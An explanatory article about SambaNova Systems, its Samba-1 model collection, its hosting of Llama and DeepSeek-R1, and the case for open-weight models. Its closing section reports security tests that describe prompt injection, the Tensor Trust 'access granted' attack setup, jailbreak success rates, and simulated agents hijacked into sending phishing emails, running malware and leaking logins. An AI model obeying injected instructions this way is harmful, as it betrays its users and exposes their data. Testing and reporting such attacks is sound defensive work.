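# SambaNova Systems and open-weight AI models

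## SambaNova and the building of Samba-1 from open models

SambaNova Systems is an American company that designs chips for artificial intelligence. It sells them in racks for customers' own data centres and also runs them itself as a cloud service. Rodrigo Liang, Kunle Olukotun and Christopher Ré founded the company in 2017. Liang, the chief executive, had worked on processors at Oracle; Olukotun and Ré are professors at Stanford. SambaNova's main competitor is Nvidia. SambaNova had raised about $1 billion by early 2024, according to SiliconANGLE. It raised another $1 billion in July 2026 at a valuation of $11 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), *Inference chip startup SambaNova valued at $11B in $1B funding round*.

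Most models that run on SambaNova's machines come from other organisations, which let anyone download them. Since 2024 Liang and his colleagues have argued that businesses should build on such models instead of renting closed ones. They have a commercial interest in this argument, since a company that rents GPT-4 from OpenAI does not need a SambaNova rack.

### Open weights and open source

A language model consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. A saved copy of those numbers is called a checkpoint. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run the model to produce answers (inference) or train it further on a smaller set of their own data (fine-tuning). An open-weight model is one whose developer has put the checkpoint online for anyone to download. With a closed model, customers send text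 to the developer's servers and get text back, but never receive the weights.

"Open-source AI" is a stricter term than "open-weight AI". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must release the weights, the code and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a similar system, though not necessarily the data itself. Many models that companies advertise as open source would not meet this definition.

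SambaNova's marketing uses "open source" for open-weight models in general, but its researchers have been more careful. In *Composition of Experts*, Jain, Raju and colleagues (2024) called the models they worked with "open weight". Samba-1 came out eight months before the definition, so SambaNova broke no agreed rule by using the looser phrase. The distinction still affects how much a customer can find out about a model.

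### One request, one model

SambaNova (2024) announced Samba-1, a collection of more than 50 models, on 28 February 2024 as a single model with one trillion parameters. Their starting points included Meta's Llama 2, Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral AI, DeepSeek Coder from China and Falcon 40B from Abu Dhabi (7B and 40B mean 7 billion and 40 billion parameters). A few models in the collection handled images or charts. University groups, start-ups and individual developers had fine-tuned many of the others for a single job, such as writing database queries, answering legal questions or chatting in Thai.

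SambaNova calls this arrangement a Composition of Experts. A router examines each request and sends it to one expert, a complete model that writes the whole answer. In an example from TechTarget's *SambaNova Systems intros Samba-1 generative AI model*, a user asks for a non-disclosure agreement and the system chooses the model that is best at drafting them.

In practice, customers often chose the expert themselves. In a sample request on SambaNova's documentation page *Samba-1*, the caller names the expert. For automatic routing, callers could use one of two routers that SambaNova recommended for chat. Each router converted the prompt into a list of numbers, with similar prompts producing similar lists. A classifier then picked an expert by comparing that list with stored examples.

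Picking the best expert turns out to be hard. Jain and colleagues first tried the obvious method, which is to label every training prompt with the model that answered it best and teach a router to predict the label. The labels had no pattern that a router could learn, because nearly identical prompts often had different winners. Prompts did cluster neatly by subject, however. So the researchers split the decision in two. A category router, CR, assigns prompt *p* to a subject such as medicine or coding, and a fixed table, CE, gives the expert for that subject:

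expert chosen for *p* = CE(CR(*p*))

They filled in the table by finding the assignment with the lowest total error that kept the selected experts within a set number of parameters. One variant sent prompts that the router could not classify with confidence to a "general" category. The system had five models with about 185 billion parameters in total and used an average of 31 billion per prompt. It scored 59.4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. That was a respectable result for 2024, but the system used newer models than Samba-1 and a different router.

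In March 2024 SambaNova also opened Sambaverse, a website and programming interface that let developers compare open models by hand. It sent one prompt to several models and displayed the answers side by side. In SambaNova's announcement, Olukotun argued for the tool on the grounds that published benchmarks do not resemble the work developers need done.

### What the trillion parameters meant

Samba-1's trillion-parameter figure was the combined size of separate models. SambaNova's documentation gives 1.3 trillion parameters for 56 models. A later product sheet, also titled SambaNova's *Samba-1*, gives the same total for 92 experts, so the figure looks more like a label than a careful count. The list of experts includes two versions of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOMChat, the second of which accepts longer inputs. If both count towards the total, they make up more than a quarter of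 it.

No answer from Samba-1 used all of its parameters. In a conventional trillion-parameter model, all the parameters are trained together and used to produce each token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. The largest expert in Samba-1 had 176 billion parameters, and many had 7 billion. Putting a Hungarian chatbot and a database expert in the same system does not make either one better at the other's task. Liang said that Samba-1 "rivals GPT-4", but the announcement contained no benchmark scores.

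Samba-1 also differs from a mixture of experts, a common design for a single large model. In that design, the "experts" are sub-networks inside the model's layers, and a gate in each such layer sends every token to a few of them. Developers train the sub-networks together, and none can work alone. Samba-1 routed each whole prompt to one model that already worked independently. A mixture-of-experts model could serve as one of Samba-1's experts.

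The looser design let SambaNova add or replace an expert without retraining the rest, and let a customer fine-tune one model without damaging another. Its drawbacks are that a routing error sends the whole prompt to the wrong model, and that someone has to support dozens of models from dozens of publishers. Matthew Eastwood, an analyst at the research firm IDC who also praised the product in SambaNova's announcement, described the second drawback to TechTarget.

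SambaNova said that inference with Samba-1 cost a tenth as much as with large single models. TechRadar advised treating this claim with caution until customers had used the system in earnest. Some saving is certain, since a 70-billion-parameter model needs far less calculation than a trillion-parameter one. But a buyer could also have run a single good 70-billion-parameter model, and routing saves nothing over that when a request goes to an expert of the same size.

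### Why the chip suits many small models

Keeping dozens of models ready is above all a memory problem. SambaNova's engineers described a test system in 2024 with 150 experts, which ran on the SN40L, a chip the company had introduced the previous September. The SN40L is a reconfigurable dataflow unit, or RDU, SambaNova's own type of AI chip. If each expert has 7 billion parameters and each parameter takes two bytes, one expert needs 14 gigabytes, and the full set needs

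150 × 7 billion × 2 bytes = 2.1 terabytes.

The SN40L has three tiers of memory, and the larger tiers are slower. SambaNova normally groups eight chips into one machine.

| Memory tier | One chip | Eight chips | 14 GB experts that fit in eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the chip itself (SRAM) | 520 MB | about 4 GB | none |
| In the chip's package (HBM) | 64 GB | 512 GB | about 36 |
| Ordinary memory beside it (DDR) | up to 1.5 TB | up to 12 TB | about 850 |

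All 150 experts therefore fit in the ordinary memory of one machine, with room to spare. When a request arrives, the machine copies the chosen expert into the faster HBM and runs it from there. The engineers report a copying rate of over a terabyte per second, so switching to a 14-gigabyte expert takes at most about 14 milliseconds. An Nvidia DGX H100, a machine with eight graphics processors, has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, enough for about 45 such experts. The rest must be stored in the host computer's memory and copied over a much slower link. SambaNova's engineers found that their machine switched models 15 times as fast as the DGX H100 and 31 times as fast as the older DGX A100. They also reported that it could replace up to 19 Nvidia machines. That figure is close to the ratio of the SambaNova machine's 12 terabytes of ordinary memory to the DGX H100's 640 gigabytes, so it applies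 to a SambaNova machine full of experts.

A second difficulty is that small models do little calculation for each number fetched from memory, which leaves a fast processor waiting for data. Conventional software makes this worse by writing the result of each step to memory and reading it back for the next. The SN40L can fuse many steps, passing results directly from one part of the chip to another. On eight RDUs, the benchmarks ran 2 to 13 times as fast with fusion as without it, but these tests did not compare the SN40L with Nvidia's hardware. For the complete system of experts, the engineers measured an overall speedup of 3.7 times over Nvidia's DGX H100 and 6.6 times over its DGX A100.

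The company made these measurements itself, on a workload its chip was designed for. Fast switching matters when requests go to many different experts. A customer who sends every request to one model rarely switches, and would need a different benchmark to choose a machine.

### Could anyone see how the models were trained?

Liang presented using open models as a matter of principle as well as engineering. He told Ajao and Sutner in *A look at SambaNova's open source AI strategy* (2024) that the company had decided some years earlier to go "fully into open source" so that everybody could "look at the entire model and how it was trained." On an undated web page, SambaNova likewise promises "complete control and transparency over the data and weights".

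This was largely true of the weights. Anyone could download Llama 2 or Mistral 7B after accepting the terms, and examine every parameter. But the parameters do not reveal which documents a model was trained on, and for most of Samba-1's base models the developers had not disclosed this. Meta described the data for Llama 2 only as a mix of publicly available online sources. Mistral AI disclosed almost nothing about the data for Mistral 7B. For DeepSeek Coder, SambaNova's documentation gives a total of two trillion tokens and a split of 87% code to 13% natural language, but does not identify the documents. Falcon's developers did publish an extract of their web data.

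Liang's claim holds in a narrower form. A bank that fine-tunes Llama 2 on its own records knows exactly what it added and how, and it can test the resulting weights in ways that a closed service would not allow. But it still cannot trace a bias in Meta's original data back to its source.

Licences also limited what customers could do. Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B came under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, but Llama 2 came under Meta's more restrictive *LLAMA 2 Community License* (2023). Its users must follow an acceptable-use policy, and companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 was released needed separate permission from Meta. Users also may not use the model's output to improve any language model outside the Llama 2 family. A customer who generated training examples with a Llama 2 expert therefore could not use them to fine-tune a Mistral expert,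 even though both were part of Samba-1. The documentation also describes BioMistral, a medical expert, as intended for research only. With automatic routing, the terms that governed an answer could change from one prompt to the next.

### What SambaNova itself released

SambaNova does not appear to have released Samba-1 for public download. Its documentation explains how to deploy the system through SambaNova's platform and states that it runs only on the SN40L. The product sheet offers customers a dedicated "instance". LLMReference's *Samba-1*, a third-party catalogue entry, lists the weights as not released but gives little detail. Many of the component models were available separately from their publishers. SambaNova's own contribution, which it sold, was the selection of models, the routing and the hardware.

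But the company had released models of its own, and the first fits Liang's description much better than Samba-1 does. In May 2023 it published BLOOMChat, a 176-billion-parameter chat model made with Together, a company that hosts open models. The two firms fine-tuned BLOOM, a multilingual model built by an international research collaboration, on three public collections of conversations and instructions. Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) described BLOOM as "trained in complete transparency". SambaNova's *BLOOMChat* (2023) names all three collections, and SambaNova also posted the code for preparing the data and training the model, so an outsider with enough computing power could have repeated the work.

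SambaNova had staff volunteers rank answers from BLOOMChat and other models in six languages, without knowing which model had written each answer. They preferred BLOOMChat to GPT-4 in about 45% of comparisons. That was a good result for an open model in 2023, though the volunteers were not independent of the company.

BLOOMChat's licence still keeps it from meeting the later definition of open source. SambaNova's *BLOOMChat-176B LICENSE v1.0* (2023) lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute the model for free, but it sets 13 restrictions on use, which anyone who redistributes the model must also impose. For example, the model may not be used to give medical advice or to generate information for law enforcement or asylum decisions. SambaNova took these restrictions from BLOOM and applied the same licence to *BLOOMChat V2.0*, which became one of the experts in Samba-1.

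SambaNova followed in 2024 with SambaLingo, a family of models that adapt Llama 2 to languages including Arabic, Thai, Hungarian and Turkish. It put the weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and included chat versions in Samba-1. The download page for *SambaLingo-Hungarian-Base* names the added training text as CulturaX, a public multilingual collection, and gives the licence as Meta's for Llama 2. SambaNova was open about its own share of the training, but Meta had not published the data it had used to train Llama 2.

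## Hosting Llama and DeepSeek-R1, and the argument for owning a model

After Samba-1, SambaNova shifted from promoting many small models to promoting a few very large ones. On 10 September 2024, SambaNova (2024) announced SambaNova Cloud, later renamed SambaCloud, which lets developers send prompts over the internet to open models running on the company's chips. It launched with Meta's Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. Anyone who logged in could use it for free, and businesses could pay for higher limits.

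SambaNova promoted its Llama service on speed, claiming 132 tokens per second for the 405-billion-parameter model and 461 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Artificial Analysis, a firm that measures the performance of AI services, also got 132 for the larger model and called it the fastest speed available at that level of intelligence. *High Gear for Llama 3.1 405B* (2024), published by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reported slightly lower speeds of 129 and 411. It placed the rival chip maker Cerebras ahead on the smaller model, at a somewhat lower price. DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, had praised SambaNova in the launch announcement, so the source was unlikely to be biased against the company. SambaNova's claim to have "the world's fastest AI platform" therefore held for the largest Llama but not for the 70-billion-parameter one.

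SambaNova also stressed that it ran Llama at full precision, with two bytes for each parameter. The largest Llama then takes up 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of fast memory in Nvidia's DGX H100, but it fits at one byte per parameter. Liang said that providers using Nvidia chips were reducing precision and that this hurt accuracy, but the announcement included no measurement of the loss.

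### The response to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out long working before it answers, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek put the weights online under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. It did not release the training data and said little about it, so R1 is open-weight but does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, as investors wondered whether advanced AI would need as many chips as they had assumed.

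The next day, SambaNova posted a CNBC interview with Liang on its *Videos* page under the headline "DeepSeek just flipped the script in favor of open source AI models". The headline is not a quotation from Liang, and it closely matches the title of Goldman's Fortune article from a day earlier, *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source*.

Liang gave his reasons in March on The Stack Overflow Podcast, in the episode *Improving on a 30-year-old hardware architecture* (2025). He called the period "a Linux moment for AI", after the free operating system that thousands of companies improve together. When DeepSeek publishes a technique, he argued, developers everywhere can use and build on it, while a closed company has to learn mostly by itself.

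But closed developers can use what open ones publish, including DeepSeek's papers, while keeping their own discoveries private. William Falcon, whose company Lightning AI sells tools for working with open models, told Goldman he would be shocked if OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had not already adopted DeepSeek's improvements. Liang's argument explains why open models improve quickly, but it does not show that they will overtake closed ones. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which publishes Llama, went further and wrote that open models were already "surpassing proprietary ones", according to The Korea Times (2025).

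R1 reasons because DeepSeek trained it to work through problems at length. Liang instead attributed its reasoning to its mixture-of-experts design, which only determines which parts of the network process each token.

### What SambaNova launched in February 2025

Other American companies offered DeepSeek models before SambaNova did. The Korea Times reported that Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia already made R1 available to their customers. *AI chipmaker Cerebras says it's been 'crushed with demand' for China's DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) reported that business demand at Cerebras was already heavy by 30 January. On the same day, SambaNova began hosting a distilled version, a 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. By March, Liang was telling the podcast that distilled versions "aren't DeepSeek models".

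The full R1, with 671 billion parameters, followed on 13 February. SambaNova said the model ran at 198 tokens per second per user on a single rack of 16 SN40L chips. Artificial Analysis measured more than 195, the fastest speed it had recorded for R1. Speed matters more for a reasoning model than for an ordinary chatbot, because the user has to wait for it to reason before it answers. Generating 5,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 25 seconds at 198 tokens per second, but would take over two minutes at 40.

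SambaNova's hardware comparison is less solid. The company said one of its racks did work that otherwise required 40 racks with 320 of the latest graphics processors, but Artificial Analysis had measured speed, not how much hardware each system needed. In a second launch text, SambaNova described the 320 processors as the ones that had powered DeepSeek's own service. A public service needs enough machines for all its users, which can be many more than one copy of the model needs. DeepSeek published most of R1's parameters at one byte each, so the weights take up roughly 671 gigabytes. Two DGX H100 machines can also hold R1, since their 16 Nvidia processors have 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total.

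A fair comparison would give the total output of both systems. SambaNova gave no total for the 320 processors, and for its own rack it gave only a target of 20,000 tokens per second "in the near future", which would serve about 100 people at once at the advertised speed. R1 does suit the SN40L in one respect, because the chip has a lot of memory and the model needs memory for all 671 billion parameters, even though it uses only about 37 billion for each token.

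### The waitlist and the promise of 100 times the capacity

At first, anyone could try R1 on SambaNova's website, but developers who wanted to use it in their own software had to join a waitlist. SambaNova gave priority to active users with a registered payment method. SambaNova's release notes (2025) show that it opened R1 to everyone on 18 March, just under five weeks after the launch. At that point R1 could handle 16,000 tokens at a time, including both prompt and answer. SambaNova had raised the limit for the distilled version to 128,000 a few days earlier. A model that reasons at length can use up 16,000 tokens quickly, so the fast version of R1 was unsuitable for long documents.

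SambaNova also promised a huge expansion by the end of 2025, but described it in different ways. In the summary at the top of its announcement, it promised "100X the capacity for DeepSeek-R1", which could mean 100 times its own capacity. Further down, it promised more than 100 times the "current global capacity", and in the second launch text it said it would serve 100 times global demand.

The company does not appear to have published a capacity figure for February or December that would show whether it kept the promise. Its release notes for the following months list new models and features but not capacity. The global version of the promise almost certainly failed, because the world's capacity in February already included Microsoft's and Amazon's services. SambaNova may have multiplied its own small initial capacity many times over, but nobody outside the company can check this.

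Coby (2026) announced in *March 26*, a notice on SambaNova's forum, that the company would remove R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1, from its public service, SambaCloud, around 31 March 2026. Customers with their own SambaNova systems could still run it.

### The argument for owning the weights

Speed gives a customer a reason to choose SambaNova's chips. Liang's reason for choosing open models is different, and he set it out in an interview with theCUBE (2025), a technology video channel. Together with his remarks on the podcast, the argument runs as follows:

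1. A company gets the most value from AI by training a model on its private data.
2. It wants to own the resulting model "in perpetuity".
3. It can do so only if it has the weights.
4. A closed vendor will not hand over its weights, because they are the intellectual property it sells.

The company therefore has to start from an open model. SambaNova made an earlier version of the argument in *Should you own your Generative AI model?* (2023), which contrasts renting a tool with building an asset. Its example is a manufacturer that trains a model on its own records to preserve the knowledge of its ageing workforce.

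The third step is the strongest, and SambaNova's own service shows why. SambaNova promises at least two to three weeks' notice before it removes a production model from SambaCloud, and may remove preview models faster. In April 2025 it dropped seven models at once, including a Japanese version of Llama that it had added less than six weeks before. Liang described the policy to theCUBE as "survival of the fittest", with SambaNova replacing models that customers do not use. Google Cloud likewise scheduled its hosted R1-0528 for retirement on 21 October 2026 and directed customers to instructions for running R1 themselves. Anyone with a copy of the weights could do that, whereas customers of a closed model cannot run it themselves after the vendor retires it.

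The fourth step is usually but not necessarily true. A vendor of closed models could license its weights to a bank under a private contract. The bank needs a copy that it is allowed to keep using, and open release is the easiest way to get one.

The first step is the most open to question, because a company can also leave the model unchanged and have software search its documents for relevant passages to add to the prompt. The valuable asset is then the collection of documents, and the company can replace the model whenever a better one appears. Ryan Donovan, who hosted the podcast, told Liang that some companies were getting huge returns just from making their data searchable, without any language model. Liang replied that this was "the first 5% of the benefit", but gave no evidence for the figure.

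Owning a model "in perpetuity" also has limited value, because a checkpoint does not improve on its own and new models quickly displace old ones on SambaCloud's list. SambaNova's 2023 paper nevertheless describes a company's fine-tuned model as an asset that grows in value over time. A bank that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 in 2024 would probably want to repeat the work on a newer model within a year or two. Its training data and tests would still be useful, more so than the old weights.

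### The limits of "ownership"

SambaNova tells customers that they "always retain ownership of any model adapted with their data". That promise covers only SambaNova and the customer, and the developer of the base model also has rights. A fine-tuned Llama remains subject to the restrictions in Meta's licence. R1's MIT licence is much less restrictive, requiring little more than keeping the copyright notice. But a hosting company can add its own terms. On Nvidia's *deepseek-r1-0528* page, users of the trial service must accept Nvidia's trial terms and its model licence, and the page lists the MIT licence as additional information.

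Customers of closed vendors also have more protection than SambaNova's paper suggests. The paper warns that passing private data to a shared model could expose a company to security problems and privacy breaches. But a vendor can process a prompt without training on it, and a contract can forbid the training. Under the terms for Anthropic's models in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, for example, Anthropic may not train on customers' inputs or outputs. In 2023, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 and use the resulting model, though OpenAI keeps the weights. A company that wants a customised model and can accept a contract does not need an open one. But such a contract is not enough if the company must be able to move the model or keep it after the vendor withdraws it.

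The argument for owning a model does not require SambaNova's hardware. Liang told the podcast that a dissatisfied customer could take a fine-tuned model and "take it somewhere else". Together AI, SambaNova's former partner on BLOOMChat and now a competitor, promotes open models to businesses for much the same reasons of cost, control and ownership, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open-weight AI models drive shift to data control* (2026). But Together runs its models on Nvidia chips. So SambaNova still has to win customers on speed, price and power consumption.

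Depending on this argument is also risky for SambaNova, because the company has little influence over how developers release and license their models. Sacra's *SambaNova's Dependence on Open Models*, a company profile for investors, points out that SambaNova's advantage would shrink if the best models became closed or their licences became stricter.

### Keeping data away from DeepSeek

SambaNova's second argument is about where data is stored. The law firm Ropes & Gray reviewed the terms of DeepSeek's own app and website in early 2025 and found several risks for businesses. DeepSeek stored personal data in China and could use what people typed to improve its technology. It offered no enterprise version with stricter terms. Chinese law governed any dispute, and users had to compensate DeepSeek for certain losses without getting the same protection in return. These terms did not apply to companies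 that downloaded the weights and ran the model themselves.

SambaNova offered two ways to use R1 without DeepSeek's own service. Customers could use SambaCloud, which ran the model in American data centres, or install a SambaNova rack inside their own network. On the podcast, Liang summed up the second option as "Don't move your data." He expected most customers to experiment in the cloud and then move the same software on-premises. They could buy the rack or pay a monthly subscription under which SambaNova managed the models. According to Liang, a rack draws about 10 kilowatts, compared with 140 for an Nvidia rack, and needs only ordinary air cooling, so a bank could install it without rebuilding its data centre.

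Both options keep prompts from reaching DeepSeek, because a downloaded model does not send prompts to its developer unless the software around it sends them. In *User Privacy*, a thread on SambaNova's forum, staff likewise said that Meta cannot see what people type into a Llama model on SambaNova's machines.

SambaNova can see customers' prompts, at least while its machines process them. Its assurances about what happens to the prompts afterward vary in strength. In its May 2025 release notes, SambaNova says that it "never stores your data". An employee replying in the thread *Data handling and retention* wrote that the company does not store prompts or train on them "by default", which leaves room for exceptions. In another thread, *Privacy & data use in developer tier*, a customer asked for a policy setting out the rules for each type of account. Staff passed the request to the legal department,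 and other customers later asked what had become of it. SambaNova's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to change it at any time, and an earlier set of terms made customers responsible for complying with the laws on any personal data they sent. There is no sign that SambaNova misused anyone's prompts, but a SambaCloud customer relies on a vendor's promise, much as a customer of Anthropic or OpenAI does.

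American data centres also mainly reassure Americans, since SambaCloud in the United States is still a foreign service for a bank in Frankfurt. Liang acknowledged this when he told the podcast that governments do not want their national models on servers in another country. SambaNova has worked with SoftBank on a service in Tokyo for Japanese companies.

### A bank's three options

Suppose a bank wants R1 to answer its loan officers' questions about customers' contracts. It could let the officers use DeepSeek's app, send the questions to SambaCloud while the service still offers R1, or buy a SambaNova rack. The table shows who would hold what in each case, under DeepSeek's terms of early 2025.

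| | DeepSeek's app | SambaCloud | The bank's own rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | DeepSeek, in China | SambaNova during processing; it says it does not store them | The bank |
| Weights in use | DeepSeek | SambaNova, though the bank can keep its own copy | The bank |
| Logs | DeepSeek | SambaNova has at least the token counts it needs for billing | The bank |
| Who can withdraw the model | DeepSeek | SambaNova, at a few weeks' notice | The bank |

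The app is unsuitable, because a loan officer who pastes in a contract gives DeepSeek a customer's financial details and permission to reuse them. SambaCloud is reasonable for trials with invented contracts. If the bank's systems run on Amazon's cloud, the bank can also use a private connection that keeps prompts off the public internet, although the prompts still reach SambaNova's machines. For real contracts, the rack gives the bank the most control, as long as the bank runs it. If SambaNova manages the rack on subscription, the bank needs to find out whether SambaNova's staff can log in and what information the rack sends back to SambaNova.

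Language models can memorise parts of their training text, so if the bank fine-tunes R1 on its contracts, the new checkpoint may reveal customers' details to anyone who can question it. The bank would have to guard the checkpoint as carefully as the contracts and restrict who could use the model, since a loan officer in one branch might otherwise extract information about another branch's customers. Keeping the contracts in a searchable database with the usual access controls avoids this problem.

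Large banks want on-premises systems. SambaNova (2026) announced in July that JPMorganChase would install SambaNova's SN40 and SN50 systems on its own premises for inference. Darrin Alves, who runs the bank's infrastructure platforms, said he looked forward to "testing its speed and security", so the bank had apparently not finished evaluating the systems.

All three options use a model that DeepSeek trained, and moving the weights to New York does not change them. R1 tends to repeat the Chinese government's position on subjects such as Taiwan even when it runs on American machines. A representative of the AI company NetMind warned in a CNBC story carried by Newsio (2025) that open models also bring a risk of data poisoning, in which someone plants material in the training data to produce biased or harmful answers. The bank can test for such behaviour but, as with Llama 2, cannot trace it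 to the training data.

A customer also should not assume that SambaNova has tested the models for safety. When Dave Vellante of theCUBE suggested that SambaNova was responsible for checking this, Liang replied that the company gives people options and chooses which models to host based on how much customers use them.

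## The 2025 security test of open models and the risks it did not measure

LatticeFlow AI, a Zurich company that sells technical assessments of AI systems, led a security test of open models in collaboration with SambaNova. Neither company was neutral. The results appeared in September 2025 in *Open GenAI Models Proven Secure for Enterprise Adoption, New Evaluation Shows*.

### Five models with and without a filter

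LatticeFlow attacked five widely used open-weight models, first as released and then with a guardrail, a separate filter that reads each prompt and blocks those it judges malicious. The attacks included prompt injection, in which someone writes text to make a model ignore its operator's instructions. For example, if a bank instructs its chatbot never to discuss an account without a password, an attacker might write a prompt to get around that rule. The score is the percentage of attacks that failed.

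| Model | Developer | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 1.8% | 98.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 33.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Meta | 51.8% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 56.3% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 61.3% | 99.4% |

LatticeFlow also reported that every model kept more than 98% "quality of service" with the filter on. Harry Ault, SambaNova's chief revenue officer, said the results confirmed that "with the right safeguards, open-source models are enterprise-ready for regulated industries". On its website, SambaNova advertises "near-flawless security (up to 99.6%)".

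The announcement's headline figure, a jump from 1.8% to 99.6%, combined the scores of two models. R1 scored 1.8% without the filter, the lowest result, and Qwen3-32B scored 99.6% with it, the highest. With the filter, R1 reached 98.6%, so 14 attacks in 1,000 still got through, compared with 4 in 1,000 for Qwen3-32B.

The unfiltered scores vary too much for openness alone to explain them. DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base model of V3, yet V3 resisted most of the attacks and R1 resisted almost none.

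### What a score measures

LatticeFlow AI's *Cybersecurity Guardrails Assessment Methodology* came out in July 2025, two months before the SambaNova results. It describes a test built on Tensor Trust, a public collection of attacks written by people. The tester tells the model to say "access granted" only when a user enters a secret code, then sends it prompts from attackers who do not know the code. The unfiltered score is the share of attacks the model resists.

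With the filter on, the tester instead shows the attack prompts to the filter and counts how many it flags, and the model never has to answer. LatticeFlow sensibly left out the protective instructions at this stage because a filter might mistake them for an attack. But the resulting score measures only the filter, so it would stay the same if a bank replaced R1 with any other model.

"Quality of service" in this methodology is the share of ordinary prompts that the filter lets through, measured on samples from eight public collections of conversations, coding requests and similar material. It does not measure how good the model's answers are or how long the filter delays them. At 98%, the filter would block about 200 prompts a day at a bank whose staff send 10,000 legitimate ones. LatticeFlow tested only messages shorter than 5,000 characters, so the figure may not hold for longer prompts,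 such as when a loan officer pastes in a whole contract.

It is unclear whether LatticeFlow used this methodology for the September test. The announcement does not cite it, and the methodology does not mention SambaNova. The two documents describe broadly similar tests, but Qwen3-32B scores about 25% without a filter in the July document, against 56.3% in September. LatticeFlow must have changed something, perhaps the attacks or the model's instructions.

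The filtered scores do not quite fit the July method either. If LatticeFlow had run the same attacks past one filter and counted only what it flagged, all five models would have had identical scores. One possible explanation is that an attack in September had to get past the filter and then fool the model as well:

share of attacks that succeed = share the filter misses × share of those that fool the model

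Attacks on R1 succeeded 98.2% of the time without the filter and 1.4% with it, which implies that the filter missed about 1.4% of attacks. The same calculation for the other four models gives between 0.9% and 1.6%. A single filter that misses a little over 1% of attacks would produce roughly the published scores, if the attacks it misses succeed about as often as the rest would without it. This is a reconstruction, and LatticeFlow may have used a different method. Either way, the filter accounts for most of the drop in successful attacks.

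The announcement does not name the filter, an omission that matters to a customer who chose an open model to keep data in-house. Of the 15 filters the July methodology covers, nine have downloadable weights. The other six run as vendors' services, including products from Microsoft and Amazon and two of Anthropic's closed Claude models. A bank that used one of these services would send every prompt to an outside company before its own model processed it.

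### The claim to beat closed models

LatticeFlow's announcement also states that the filtered open models outperformed closed ones, but it includes no scores for closed models. A fair comparison would put the same filter in front of both. Since the filter accounts for most of the open models' score, a closed model behind it would probably score about 99% too.

Nor would 99% on a fixed list of attacks mean 99% protection from a determined attacker, who can keep rewriting a prompt until one version works. If a filter misses 1% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

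1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, because a skilled attacker learns from each failure. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have 10 attempts. That figure covers AI safeguards in general, not LatticeFlow's filter, but it still suggests that a bank should limit what its chatbot can access so that a successful attack does little damage.

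### The US government's tests

A week after LatticeFlow's announcement, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published much less favorable results for DeepSeek in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. One test used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording prompts so that a model answers requests it would normally refuse. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

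CAISI also tested agents, models that can act through tools such as email. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented CAISI's findings as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", so they also served a political purpose. But LatticeFlow also found that R1 has little protection against attacks, giving the unfiltered model a score of 1.8%. The two organisations used different attacks, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

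CAISI ran the downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's own service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI's results therefore describe DeepSeek's models without the protection a service can add. LatticeFlow's results suggest that a filter can stop most known attacks on these models. CAISI's test also did not compare open models with closed ones, since one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is open-weight.

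In May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, but it published only capability and cost results, with no jailbreak test. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered safeguards as well. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June, and its safeguards worked better than those of the earlier DeepSeek models. Publicly known hijacking attacks never worked on it, though it resisted attacks tailored to it less well than the closed American models did. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak.

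But GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software and contained no openly malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without any added filter and the closed American models with their vendors' filters on, to match what people would encounter in practice. The comparison overstates the gap between them for a bank that adds its own filter to GLM-5.2. It understates the gap for someone who wants to misuse GLM-5.2, because that person can also alter the weights so that the model stops refusing.

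### Risk to the company and risk to the public

Companies that deploy a model face the risk that someone will trick their chatbot, and LatticeFlow tested that risk. A company controls its chatbot and can add a filter, restrict access or switch to another model. The public faces a different risk from people who download the same weights to commit fraud or break into computers, because those people have no reason to add a filter.

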